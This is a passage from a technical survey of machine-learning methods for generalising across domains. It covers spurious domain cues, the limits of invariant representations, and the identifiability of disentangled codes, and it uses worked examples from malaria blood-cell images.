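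In theory, if a model has access to every cause of the outcome, the predictor based on those causes has the smallest possible worst-case squared error over all shifts that leave the outcome's mechanism unchanged. But the shift a clinic encounters may be far from the worst case. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves worst-case optimality for a model of intensive-care outcomes that uses only direct causes, but reports that a version using all the variables performed better. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks on real tabular data in which standard models consistently matched or beat methods designed for shift. It points out that the features in such tables mostly cause the label, which may be why the standard models did well.

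### Two cues with known error rates

A small example shows how large a shift must be before discarding the domain cue improves accuracy. Suppose a binary label takes both values equally often, and two binary cues are independent given the label. The semantic cue agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, while the domain cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in training.

The semantic cue favours the label it points to by 3 to 1, and the domain cue by 9 to 1. The odds multiply to 27 to 1 when the cues match, and still favour the domain cue's label by 9 to 3 when they conflict. The most accurate predictor in training therefore always follows the domain cue, and the semantic cue affects only how confident it is. Its accuracy in a new domain equals the proportion of cases there in which the domain cue points to the correct label.

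| Domain cue's agreement at test time | Predictor learned from both cues | Domain cue discarded | Best predictor for the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% (weaker) | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% (no correlation) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% (reversed) | 10% | 75% | 90% |

Discarding the domain cue improves accuracy only if the cue's agreement with the label falls below 75%, the accuracy of the cue that would replace it. A spurious correlation that weakens from 90% to 80% is therefore still more useful than the replacement. Discarding the domain cue lowers accuracy by 15 points if nothing changes and raises it by 65 points if the correlation reverses. Whether to discard it depends on how likely a reversal is, which cannot be inferred from training accuracy.

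The whole gain in this calculation comes from deleting the domain cue, not from separating the cues. If an encoder puts each cue in its own coordinate and keeps both, the probability of the label given the pair is unchanged, so the best classifier still follows the domain cue and still scores 10% after a reversal. Separation helps by making it possible to delete the domain cue without losing any of the other cue. If the coordinates held the sum and the difference of the cues instead, deleting either one would lose part of both. Retraining the classifier's last layer is an alternative to deletion, since it can reduce the classifier's reliance on a cue that remains in the code.

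Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, tested almost exactly this example on simulated data. Their domain cue agreed with the label 95% of the time in one training domain, 70% in another and 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test domain. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) scored 74.9%, which is about the most the semantic cue allows. IRM trains for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, so it depends on the gap between 95% and 70%. If the domain cue had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, it would have looked as stable as the semantic cue.

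### When label frequencies differ between domains

Methods that remove domain information can remove too much. Many domain adaptation methods aim for an *invariant representation*, one with the same distribution in the source and target domains. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a case where a representation is perfectly invariant but useless.

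Their source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Their target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the representation is invariant. But the upper half of the interval now has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, with the labels reversed in the lower half. Any classifier using this representation is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at every point, so its two error rates add up to 1 and lowering the source error raises the target error.

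Both domains in that example have equal numbers of each label. When label frequencies differ, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every method of this type. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be a classifier's error rates on the source and target, and let $z$ be the representation. Then

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_S(y),p_T(y)\big)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_S(z),p_T(z)\big)\Big)^2$$

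whenever the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the representations do. Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The limit arises because the classifier receives only $z$, so its predictions cannot differ between domains by more than $z$ does. If $z$ has the same distribution at two clinics, the classifier must predict the same infection rate at both. Its error rate at each clinic is at least the gap between the predicted and true infection rates, so if the true rates are 50% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. The theorem's lower bound for this case is only about 7 points, but it also covers representations that are only approximately invariant.

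The distribution of a good semantic code should therefore differ between clinics when label frequencies differ, because a clinic with more parasites should produce more codes that indicate parasites. DSR's domain adversary penalises any difference between domains in the semantic code, so it works against the label classifier in this case. DIVA's KL penalty avoids the conflict by comparing cells with the same diagnosis. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the limit and calls methods that learn invariant representations while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

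Zhao and colleagues also trained a standard adversarial method to transfer between three collections of digit images whose label frequencies differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The limit would lead us to expect this decline, and they saw it again with deliberately unbalanced datasets. Label frequencies may not be the cause, though, since long training can hurt a model on new data for other reasons.

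### Using the domain variable instead of discarding it

In the two-cue example, a predictor without the domain cue scores 75% after a reversal, while the best predictor for the test domain scores 90%. A cue that is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, as long as we know which it is. Several methods try to infer this from unlabelled data in the test domain.

Such data are enough in the example. If the domain cue agrees with the label a fraction $q$ of the time, the two cues agree with each other a fraction $0.25+q/2$ of the time. That is 70% in training and 30% after a reversal, so counting how often the cues match gives an estimate of $q$ without labels.

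Zuo and Wang use this kind of signal to decide which features to keep. Their method fits a separate predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data. It then learns which predictor works best in environments with particular variances and correlations, and uses the same statistics to choose one for a new environment. This improved on fixed choices of features in simulations and in two applications, though the gain was small in one of them, predicting income from census data. They also prove that in some cases no statistic of the unlabelled data can guide the choice, because a shift in a hidden cause and a shift in its proxy can have identical effects on the features but require opposite choices.

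**Relearning what the domain cue means.** Eastwood and colleagues go further with a method called *Stable Feature Boosting* (SFB). It splits the representation into a stable part, whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains, and an unstable part. At test time, the stable part supplies provisional labels $\hat y$ for the new domain's unlabelled data, and a new classifier learns to predict these *pseudo-labels* from the unstable part $v$. The pseudo-labels contain errors, so SFB corrects for them:

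$$p(y=1\mid v)=\frac{p(\hat y=1\mid v)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on the two classes.

In the reversed two-cue example, the semantic cue can serve as the pseudo-label, which makes both accuracies 0.75. The pseudo-label is 1 in 30% of test cases whose domain cue is 1. The formula gives $(0.30+0.75-1)/0.5=0.10$, which is the true frequency of label 1 among these cases. SFB thus learns that a domain cue of 1 now indicates label 0, using only pseudo-labels that are wrong a quarter of the time. It then adds the log-odds from the two cues and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise be counted twice. The result is the best predictor for the new domain.

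The correction assumes that the stable and unstable parts are independent given the label, because otherwise the errors in the pseudo-labels would depend on $v$. The stable predictor must also be *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, because SFB estimates $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ from those probabilities.

On the simulated data above, SFB scored 89.2%, close to the ideal 90%. It also scored 88.6% on a second simulation that violated the independence assumption, so the assumption is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. A more realistic test used PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in seven categories, with each style in turn as the unseen domain. The averages over the four styles were:

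| Method | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% |
| Ordinary training, then adaptation with its own pseudo-labels | 77.6% |
| SFB, stable part only | 78.8% |
| SFB, both parts | 81.2% |

Separating the features and discarding the unstable ones gained less than one point over ordinary training. Restoring the unstable features and relearning their meaning gained about two and a half points more. The pseudo-label method used the same unlabelled test images as SFB, so access to those images does not by itself explain SFB's gain. On tumour slides from several hospitals, however, Eastwood and colleagues found that all methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

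**Allowing label frequencies to change.** Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, object that SFB assumes a fixed $p(y\mid s)$, which fails when label frequencies differ between domains. Their method, Bias-Aware Generalization (BAG), uses a variational autoencoder to split the representation into "content" and "bias", their names for the semantic and domain variables. It assumes that content depends only on the label and combines the two parts as

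$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid s,v)}{p(y=0\mid s,v)}=\log\frac{p(y=1\mid v)}{p(y=0\mid v)}+\log\frac{p(s\mid y=1)}{p(s\mid y=0)}.$$

The last term is the same in every domain. In the earlier parasite example, a positive test multiplies the odds of infection by 3 at any clinic. The starting odds differ between clinics (1 to 1 at one, 1 to 9 at another), and BAG estimates these from the domain variable. It trains one predictor per source domain, weights each one by how closely the image's domain code matches its source, and then adjusts the result with pseudo-labels, as SFB does.

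Li and colleagues prove that the domain variable lowers the expected loss whenever it carries information about the label that the content lacks. The proof compares the best possible predictors within a single distribution, so it does not show that a predictor learned in one domain will do better in another. The two-cue predictor that falls to 10% also meets this condition in training.

BAG averaged 83.4% on PACS, against 81.5% for the best rival and 81.2% for SFB. It scored 72.0% on Office-Home and 44.8% on DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles. The best rival on those two, GMDG, was within 0.3 points on both, so PACS provides the main evidence that BAG improves on other recent methods. BAG beat ordinary training by about four points or more on each collection, but unlike ordinary training, it adapts to unlabelled test images.

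**Choosing between source classifiers.** *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LADDER, a method that uses the domain variable to select and weight classifiers instead of including it in their input. LADDER trains a semantic encoder and a style encoder, freezes both, and fits a separate classifier on the semantic codes from each source domain. For a new domain, it measures how far the distribution of the unlabelled images' style codes is from that of each source. It then averages the outputs of the classifiers from the nearest sources, giving closer sources more weight.

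This design suits domains in which the same content should lead to different predictions. Adding style as an input to a linear classifier would shift its scores without changing the weight on each semantic feature, whereas LADDER can change those weights. LADDER assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules, which is plausible for two forest cameras but could fail for two hospitals that use the same stain on very different patients.

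Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images in 62 land-use categories and on automatic-camera photographs of 182 animal species. They also tested a version that weights every source classifier equally and so doesn't use style at test time. ARM-CML is a rival method that also adapts its predictions to unlabelled test images. The *macro F1* score counts every species equally, however rare.

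| Method | Satellite images, accuracy | Animals, accuracy | Animals, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% | 4.5% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

On the satellite images, LADDER gains 3.5 points over ordinary training, but equal weights account for 3.0 of them, so knowing the new domain's style adds only 0.5. On the animal photographs, knowing the style adds 17 points of accuracy, perhaps because the style of a camera's pictures helps predict which animals usually walk past it. If so, a method that discarded the domain variable would lose useful information. LADDER's macro F1 on these photographs is barely above that of ordinary training and below that of ARM-CML, so the accuracy gain comes mostly from common species.

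## Can data alone determine the right separation?

A model can discard stain colour only if it has stored stain colour separately from the parasite. Whether training data can ensure this is a question of *identifiability*. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a probabilistic model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data.

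One example is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so it is the same for a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 as for a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. More tosses or a better estimation method would not distinguish these two cases, because the ambiguity comes from the model.

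Some ambiguity is acceptable. It makes no difference whether a model stores tint in its third coordinate or its fifth, but it does matter if the model mixes tint and parasite in one coordinate.

### Two Gaussian factors and a rotation

Let $s$ measure how strongly a cell shows signs of a parasite and let $v$ measure its tint. Suppose that both are independent standard Gaussians, and that a decoder $g$ turns them into an image $x=g(s,v)$. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

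$$a=\frac{s-v}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{s+v}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussians too. A second decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the image:

$$\tilde g(a,b)=g\!\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\,\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

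The two models produce the same images with the same probabilities, but in the second model, changing $a$ alone alters both the parasite and the tint.

The same trick works for any angle and any number of factors, because the standard Gaussian density depends only on distance from the origin. An ordinary variational autoencoder uses this density as its prior. The bound it maximises may still be higher for one rotation than for others, because its encoder usually outputs Gaussians with independent coordinates. But that difference comes from the encoder's design, so the rotation with the highest bound need not match the true factors.

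Both representations fit the unlabelled training images equally well, but the rotation matters for prediction. Suppose the label is 1 whenever $s$ is positive. A classifier that uses the sign of $s$ is always right, while one that uses the sign of $b$ is right 75% of the time. If the tint in a new domain is two standard deviations higher on average, the first classifier is still always right, but the second's accuracy falls to 57%.

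Gaussians are a special case. If $s$ and $v$ were uniform, their joint values would fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation would turn it into a diamond. The rotated coordinates would then be dependent, because when one is near its extreme, the other must be near zero. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover independent non-Gaussian factors from a linear mixture, up to their order, sign and scale, but images are not linear mixtures of tint and parasite.

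### Why independence is not enough

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function can be any nonlinear function, there are always infinitely many solutions. The construction behind this result goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952, and a table of children's ages and heights can illustrate it.

Height depends on age, but a child's height percentile among children of the same age does not, since a tenth of the children at every age are in the bottom tenth. Age and height-for-age are therefore independent, and together they reproduce the table. One could just as well start from height and compute each child's age percentile among children of the same height. That gives another independent pair, which reproduces the table equally well. In general, for any two continuous variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, the quantity

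$$z=P(X_2<x_2\mid X_1=x_1)$$

is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd: by the test of independence alone, any observed variable could be one of the true factors.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of the result aimed at disentanglement. Let $z$ have two or more independent coordinates with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

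1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Turn each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as the 45-degree rotation. The result is still a set of independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, one coordinate at a time.

For two uniform factors, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) in Gaussian terms, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.76) when converted back to uniform terms. If only the first factor rises, from 0.84 to 0.98, both new coordinates rise to 0.92. So nonlinear mixing can be undetectable from the data even for uniform factors, where a plain rotation is detectable because it turns the square they fill.

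A decoder that first applies $f^{-1}$ produces the same images from the mixed coordinates. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the two models, so any representation it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them. The same problem applies to separating blocks, because the matrix in the third step mixes every coordinate with every other, including those in other blocks.

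The theorem covers priors with independent coordinates, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other priors. It also concerns arbitrary generative models, whereas real images may have structure that a method could exploit. Exploiting that structure requires an assumption that biases the method toward some solutions and an assumption about the data under which those solutions are the right ones.

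### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training six variants of the variational autoencoder designed to produce disentangled codes. They trained each variant at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, on seven collections of simple images with known factors, such as shape, position and colour. They used the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions for all of the more than 12,000 models, and computed six disentanglement scores for each.

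On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed beat a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The researchers fixed the six regularisation strengths in advance, so the methods might have overlapped less with other settings.

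Someone without factor labels would also struggle to pick out the good runs. Reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and similar quantities showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried choosing a setting by its score in one run and reusing it elsewhere, then compared the result with a randomly chosen model:

| Where they reused the setting | How often it matched or beat a random model |
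|---|---|
| Same data set, same score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

Most of the penalties act on codes sampled from the encoder, but people usually use the encoder's mean as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less correlated and the mean codes more correlated, except in a method that penalises correlation among the means directly.

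Finally, the researchers tested whether disentanglement had a practical benefit. They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees to predict the true factors from each representation. Higher disentanglement scores went with higher accuracy on some data sets, but the relation was weak or absent on others. Even where it held, the scores might partly have measured how much information a representation contained. The researchers also measured how well each representation supported learning from few labels, by dividing accuracy with 100 labelled examples by accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably do better on this measure.

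This negative result provides little evidence about generalisation under shift, because few of the models were reliably disentangled and the task involved no change of domain. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, including an added set of images of a real robotic arm, and reached the same conclusions.

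Agreement between runs would not have shown that the model had found the true factors either. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning the same representation every time from learning the true factors. It proves that if a decoder nearly preserves local distances, the codes from separate runs approximately agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, and that ICA can remove most of the remaining rotation. Concluding that the codes match the true factors requires a further assumption about how the data are generated.

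### What class and domain labels add

Labels rule out the rotation in the first example. Suppose $s$ has mean $m_y$, which depends on the diagnosis, and $v$ has mean $\mu_d$, which depends on the patient. The rotated coordinate $a$ then has mean $(m_y-\mu_d)/\sqrt2$, which differs between patients with the same diagnosis. DIVA's prior for the semantic code depends on the diagnosis alone, so it cannot fit $a$ as well as it fits $s$.

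The conditional prior helps here. An accurate label classifier would not be enough to determine the separation because, as Sevetlidis (2026) notes in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, one can append the patient's tint to any representation and have the classifier ignore it, which leaves every prediction unchanged in every domain.

Ilse and colleagues give two reasons why DIVA avoids the impossibility theorem. The first is that it trains with class and domain labels. This is sound, since the theorem concerns unlabelled data, but it does not prove that recovery is possible.

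The second reason is that DIVA enforces a factorised distribution over its three codes, $q(z)=q(z_d)\,q(z_x)\,q(z_y)$. This argument fails because the theorem already assumes independent coordinates and the function $f$ preserves their independence, so the correct and mixed representations are equally factorised. DIVA's design also doesn't guarantee the factorisation. The codes are independent for a given image, but if two encoders both recorded tint, their codes would be dependent across images. The KL penalties discourage this but don't prevent it.

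The experimental support is also indirect. On the rotated digits, Ilse and colleagues compared DIVA with an autoencoder that had one undivided code, a standard Gaussian prior and the same two classifiers. DIVA scored 97.2% and the undivided model 93.9%. Splitting the code helped in this comparison, but the undivided model's domain classifier also forced domain information into the code that predicted the label. The comparison does not show that DIVA's blocks match the true variables.

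For the blood cells, probes were trained to predict the diagnosis from each block. On held-out patients, the semantic code gave accuracies between 88% and 97%, while the other two codes did about as well as always guessing the more common diagnosis, or worse. These accuracies are limited evidence of separation because, with 80–90% of cells in one class, information in a code could raise the estimated chance of the rarer diagnosis from 5% to 40% without changing any prediction. The probes also did not test whether the semantic code contained information about the patient, which is the leak that matters most for a new patient.

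### Ambiguities that labels leave behind

Suppose the encoder's semantic block contains $h(z_y)$ instead of the true semantic code $z_y$, where $h$ is a rotation or any other invertible function. The classifier can undo $h$ and make the same prediction for every image, in old domains and new ones. If $h$ is a rotation, a linear classifier can do this by rotating its weights. A complicated $h$ might make the classifier harder to learn from few examples, but no information is lost. Invertible changes inside the domain or residual block are also harmless, because the classifier never uses those blocks.

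Suppose DIVA's domain code has two coordinates, tint and cell width. Mean tint varies from patient to patient, while width has a standard Gaussian distribution in every patient. The residual code has one coordinate, cell length, which is also a standard Gaussian in every patient. If width and length trade places and the decoder swaps them back, the probabilities of the images and the KL penalties stay the same. The patient classifier does just as well, because neither width nor length helps identify a patient. No amount of labelled data can therefore determine which of the two belongs in the domain code and which in the residual code.

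This matters if a researcher wants to interpret the domain code, but it doesn't affect predictions from the semantic code. Neither does domain information that ends up in the residual block. In a version of DIVA with two-dimensional codes, Ilse and colleagues found that a digit's rotation angle, which was the domain, correlated with one coordinate of the residual code.

**Between the semantic and residual blocks.** A coordinate that does not vary with the diagnosis can also sit in the semantic block, which is riskier. Domain labels can reveal only factors that differ between the training domains. If every training image came from one microscope, and focus varied slightly from cell to cell but not between patients, patient labels would give no reason to treat focus as a domain variable. It might then end up as a spare coordinate in the semantic code. The best classifier for the training distribution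 would ignore it, but a network fitted to limited data might give it some weight, and that network's behaviour on images from a much blurrier microscope would be unpredictable.

**When diagnosis and patient go together.** The most harmful ambiguity arises if class and domain are correlated in training. Take the extreme case in which one clinic supplied only infected cells, all fairly dark, and another only uninfected cells, all fairly pale. Let the parasite signal $s$ and the tint $v$ both have mean $+1$ for the first clinic and $-1$ for the second, with independent standard Gaussian noise. The class label and the domain label are now the same variable under two names. If $s$ and $v$ trade places between the semantic and domain blocks, every term in DIVA's objective can keep its value, yet the resulting classifiers behave very differently in a new clinic:

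| Content of the semantic code | Training accuracy | Tint unrelated to diagnosis | Tint reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Tint only | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Both | 92% | 71% | 50% |

The label classifier alone would favour the last row, because two noisy signals predict the training labels better than one.

A weaker correlation makes the correct solution easier to find in principle. If the second clinic also supplied some pale cells with parasites, the model could no longer swap the two variables without fitting the data less well. But a large label weight can still outweigh the KL penalty. For the blood cells, Ilse and colleagues set $\alpha_y$ to 75,000, while $\beta$ rose only to 1. At those weights, a reduction of 0.001 in the average label loss offsets an increase of 75 in the KL penalty. Tint would barely improve the predictions once the parasite alone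 predicted the training labels almost perfectly, but until then the penalty would do little to stop the model from using tint as well.

Their experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. The same digits appeared at every rotation angle, so class and domain were exactly independent. They also chose malaria patients with similar shares of infected cells, a similarity they describe as necessary for successful domain generalisation.

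## Which assumptions make the separation recoverable, and do they guarantee generalisation?

The impossibility results concern unlabelled images and an unrestricted decoder, so every positive theorem requires extra information, restricts how latent variables produce images, or does both. The first four approaches below range from needing a recorded variable for every image to needing only one labelled domain. The later approaches vary or relax the assumptions of the first four.

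### Labels and other recorded variables

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that a variational autoencoder can recover its latent variables if it also receives an *auxiliary variable* $u$, such as a class label, a time or a domain number. They assume that:

- given $u$, the $n$ latent coordinates are independent, and each follows a distribution with $k$ parameters that depend on $u$ (a Gaussian has two, for its mean and spread);
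- the image is an injective function of the code plus independent noise, so that different codes give different noise-free images;
- $u$ takes at least $nk+1$ values, and the parameters change between them in $nk$ linearly independent directions.

The proof works by subtraction. Without noise, the log-probability of an image with code $z$ is

$$\log p(x\mid u)=T(z)\cdot\lambda(u)+a(x)-b(u),$$

where $\lambda(u)$ lists the parameters, $T(z)$ lists the functions of the code that they multiply, and $a(x)$ collects everything that depends on the image alone. Subtracting the same expression for a reference value $u_0$ removes $a(x)$, which includes the complicated effect of the decoder. If a second model with code $\tilde z$ fits the data equally well, then

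$$T(z)\cdot\big(\lambda(u)-\lambda(u_0)\big)=\tilde T(\tilde z)\cdot\big(\tilde\lambda(u)-\tilde\lambda(u_0)\big)+\text{a constant for each }u.$$

These $nk$ equations are enough to solve for $T(z)$ as a linear function of $\tilde T(\tilde z)$. The codes can therefore differ only by a linear mixture and by stretching of individual coordinates. With some further smoothness, the mixture reduces to a reordering when $k$ is at least 2. This reduction fails when the coordinates are Gaussian and only their means change, because the codes can then still differ by a rotation.

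The theorem doesn't cover DIVA on the malaria data, although DIVA's priors have a similar form, depending on the diagnosis and the patient. Even one Gaussian coordinate with a changing mean and spread needs three values of $u$, and the data have only two diagnoses. DIVA's residual code also has the same prior for every image, so it provides none of the required variation. DIVA's separation may still be recoverable, because the model also specifies which label affects which block, which the theorem doesn't use.

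In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 values of $u$, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered the variables with a correlation above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder failed. Their guarantee for training assumes infinite data, an encoder family that contains the exact posterior, and an optimiser that finds the best solution. They also withdrew a claim about discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

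### Pairs of images with the same content

A researcher who cannot record a useful $u$ may still be able to alter an image without changing what matters in it. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs of an image $x$ and an altered copy $\tilde x$. "Content" is whatever the alteration leaves fixed, and "style" is whatever it may change. Style can depend on content, so the result doesn't need the independence that the previous theorem assumed.

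An encoder $g$ with as many outputs as there are content variables minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H\big(g(x)\big).$$

The first term makes the two codes agree. The second rewards high entropy $H$, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same code. If the image is a smooth, invertible function of content and style, and every style variable has some chance of moving to any nearby value, then the best encoder's output is an invertible function of the content alone.

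The proof first constructs an encoder that gives both members of each pair the same code and spreads the codes uniformly, which maximises their entropy. Any other optimal encoder must do equally well on both the agreement and entropy terms. If its code depended on style anywhere, the two codes in a pair would differ with positive probability, and the agreement term, which measures the difference between them, would exceed zero. If it lost some of the content, it could not reach the maximum entropy.

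In practice, it is hard to make an alteration that changes the right things. The researchers rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, colours and rotations, then measured how well the learned code predicted each factor, with 1 as a perfect score. When they changed the hues in the rendering program, the code predicted the object's class perfectly. When they distorted the colours of the finished image instead, the score for class fell to 0.42. Adding small random crops brought it back to 1.00, but the score for object position was still 0.69, even though cropping changes position.

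For blood cells, the obvious alteration is to change the colours. A mild change would make tint a style variable, but Giemsa stain also makes the parasite pink, so a strong change could erase the evidence for the diagnosis. Recolouring also leaves the cell's shape unchanged, so shape would end up in the content code alongside the parasite. Separating the residual variable would require a second alteration that changed the cell's shape without changing the parasite.

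### Several domains without pairs

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, use domain numbers instead of pairs. They divide the code into a part $z_c$, whose distribution is the same in every domain, and a part $z_s$ with $n_s$ coordinates, whose distribution changes. Each coordinate of $z_s$ is a domain-specific increasing function of an underlying variable $\tilde z_s$. For tint, $\tilde z_s$ might be how dark a cell is compared with others from the same patient. The label depends on $z_c$ and $\tilde z_s$, so the method adjusts $z_s$ for the domain and keeps the adjusted version for prediction.

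Like Khemakhem and colleagues, they assume that the coordinates are independent within each domain and that an invertible function turns them into an image. Their requirement on the number of domains is weaker, because it depends only on $n_s$, the number of coordinates that change. With $2n_s+1$ sufficiently different domains, they can recover each changing coordinate separately, up to order and stretching. A model with 64 coordinates, of which four change, needs nine domains instead of 129.

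Recovering the fixed part as a block requires another assumption, *domain variability*. Under this assumption, any set of codes that has positive probability in every domain, and that cannot be defined by the values of $z_c$ alone, must have different probabilities in at least two domains.

The proof starts from the fact that the learned fixed part has the same distribution in every domain. Any range of its values therefore corresponds to a set of true codes with the same probability in every domain. By the assumption, $z_c$ alone determines whether a code is in that set. Since this holds for every range, the learned fixed part depends only on $z_c$.

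Two patients may not vary enough. Suppose the parasite signal $s$ is a standard Gaussian in both, while tint $v$ has mean $+1$ in one and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The quantity $s+v^2$ then has the same distribution in both patients, although it depends on tint. A third patient with a mean tint of 3 exposes the mistake, because the average of $s+v^2$ is 10 in that patient and 2 in the others. (The independence assumption also rules out this code, but a later theorem without that assumption relies on domain variability alone.)

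Kong and colleagues argue that a set is very unlikely to have the same probability in every domain when there are many different domains. But if the assumption is taken literally, no finite number of domains satisfies it when the changing variables are continuous. Lyapunov's 1940 theorem implies that for any finite number of patients, some set of tints has a probability of exactly one half in all of them. Such a set may be too irregular for any realistic encoder to use, but then the guarantee depends on the limits of the encoder as well as on the data.

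In simulations with two fixed and two changing variables, the average recovery score rose from 0.63 with three domains to 0.77 with five and 0.88 with nine. Kong and colleagues also built a practical method, iMSDA, which averaged 93.5% accuracy on PACS using unlabelled target images. Most of its gain, from 82.1% to 92.0%, came from a term that makes predictions on those images more confident. The generative part, which the theorem justifies, added 1.5 points on PACS and 0.4 points on Office-Home.

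The fixed part contains the parasite only if infection is equally common in every patient. If one patient has many more infected cells, the parasite's distribution changes too, so the model has to treat it as a changing variable, like tint.

### A single labelled domain

The causal semantic generative model (CSG) of Liu and colleagues needs neither pairs nor domain numbers. It uses labels from one domain and allows the semantic variable $s$ and the other variation $v$ to be correlated. The images and labels follow

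$$x=f(s,v)+\text{noise},\qquad p(y\mid s)\ \text{given by}\ g(s).$$

The theorem assumes that $f$ is bijective, $g$ is injective and both are smooth. The noise must be Gaussian or similarly well behaved, or else vanishingly small. The logarithm of $p(s,v)$ must be bounded, which rules out an exact relation between $s$ and $v$. For example, if every dark cell had a parasite and no pale cell did, no method could determine whether the label described the cell's shade or the parasite.

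If a learned model matches the distribution of images and labels exactly, its semantic code depends only on the true $s$. Once the noise is removed from the images mathematically, the learned and true models must assign the same label probabilities to each noise-free image, so $\tilde g(\tilde s)=g(s)$. Since $\tilde g$ is injective, this equation determines $\tilde s$ from $s$ alone. Liu and colleagues explain more intuitively that mixing $v$ into the semantic code adds variation unrelated to the label, which makes predictions worse. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the model breaks the symmetry between the blocks by letting only $s$ affect the label.

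The assumption that $g$ is continuous and injective limits how many coordinates $s$ can have. With two diagnoses, $g(s)$ amounts to a single number, the probability of infection. A continuous injective function cannot map two coordinates to one, so $s$ can have only one coordinate, and the theorem would not cover a semantic code for both the size and the position of a parasite. With the seven categories of PACS, $s$ could have up to six coordinates.

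Liu and colleagues then bound the effect of a change of domain. They compare the learned model's prediction $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ with the best prediction for the new domain, $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}^*[y\mid x]$. To leading order in the noise,

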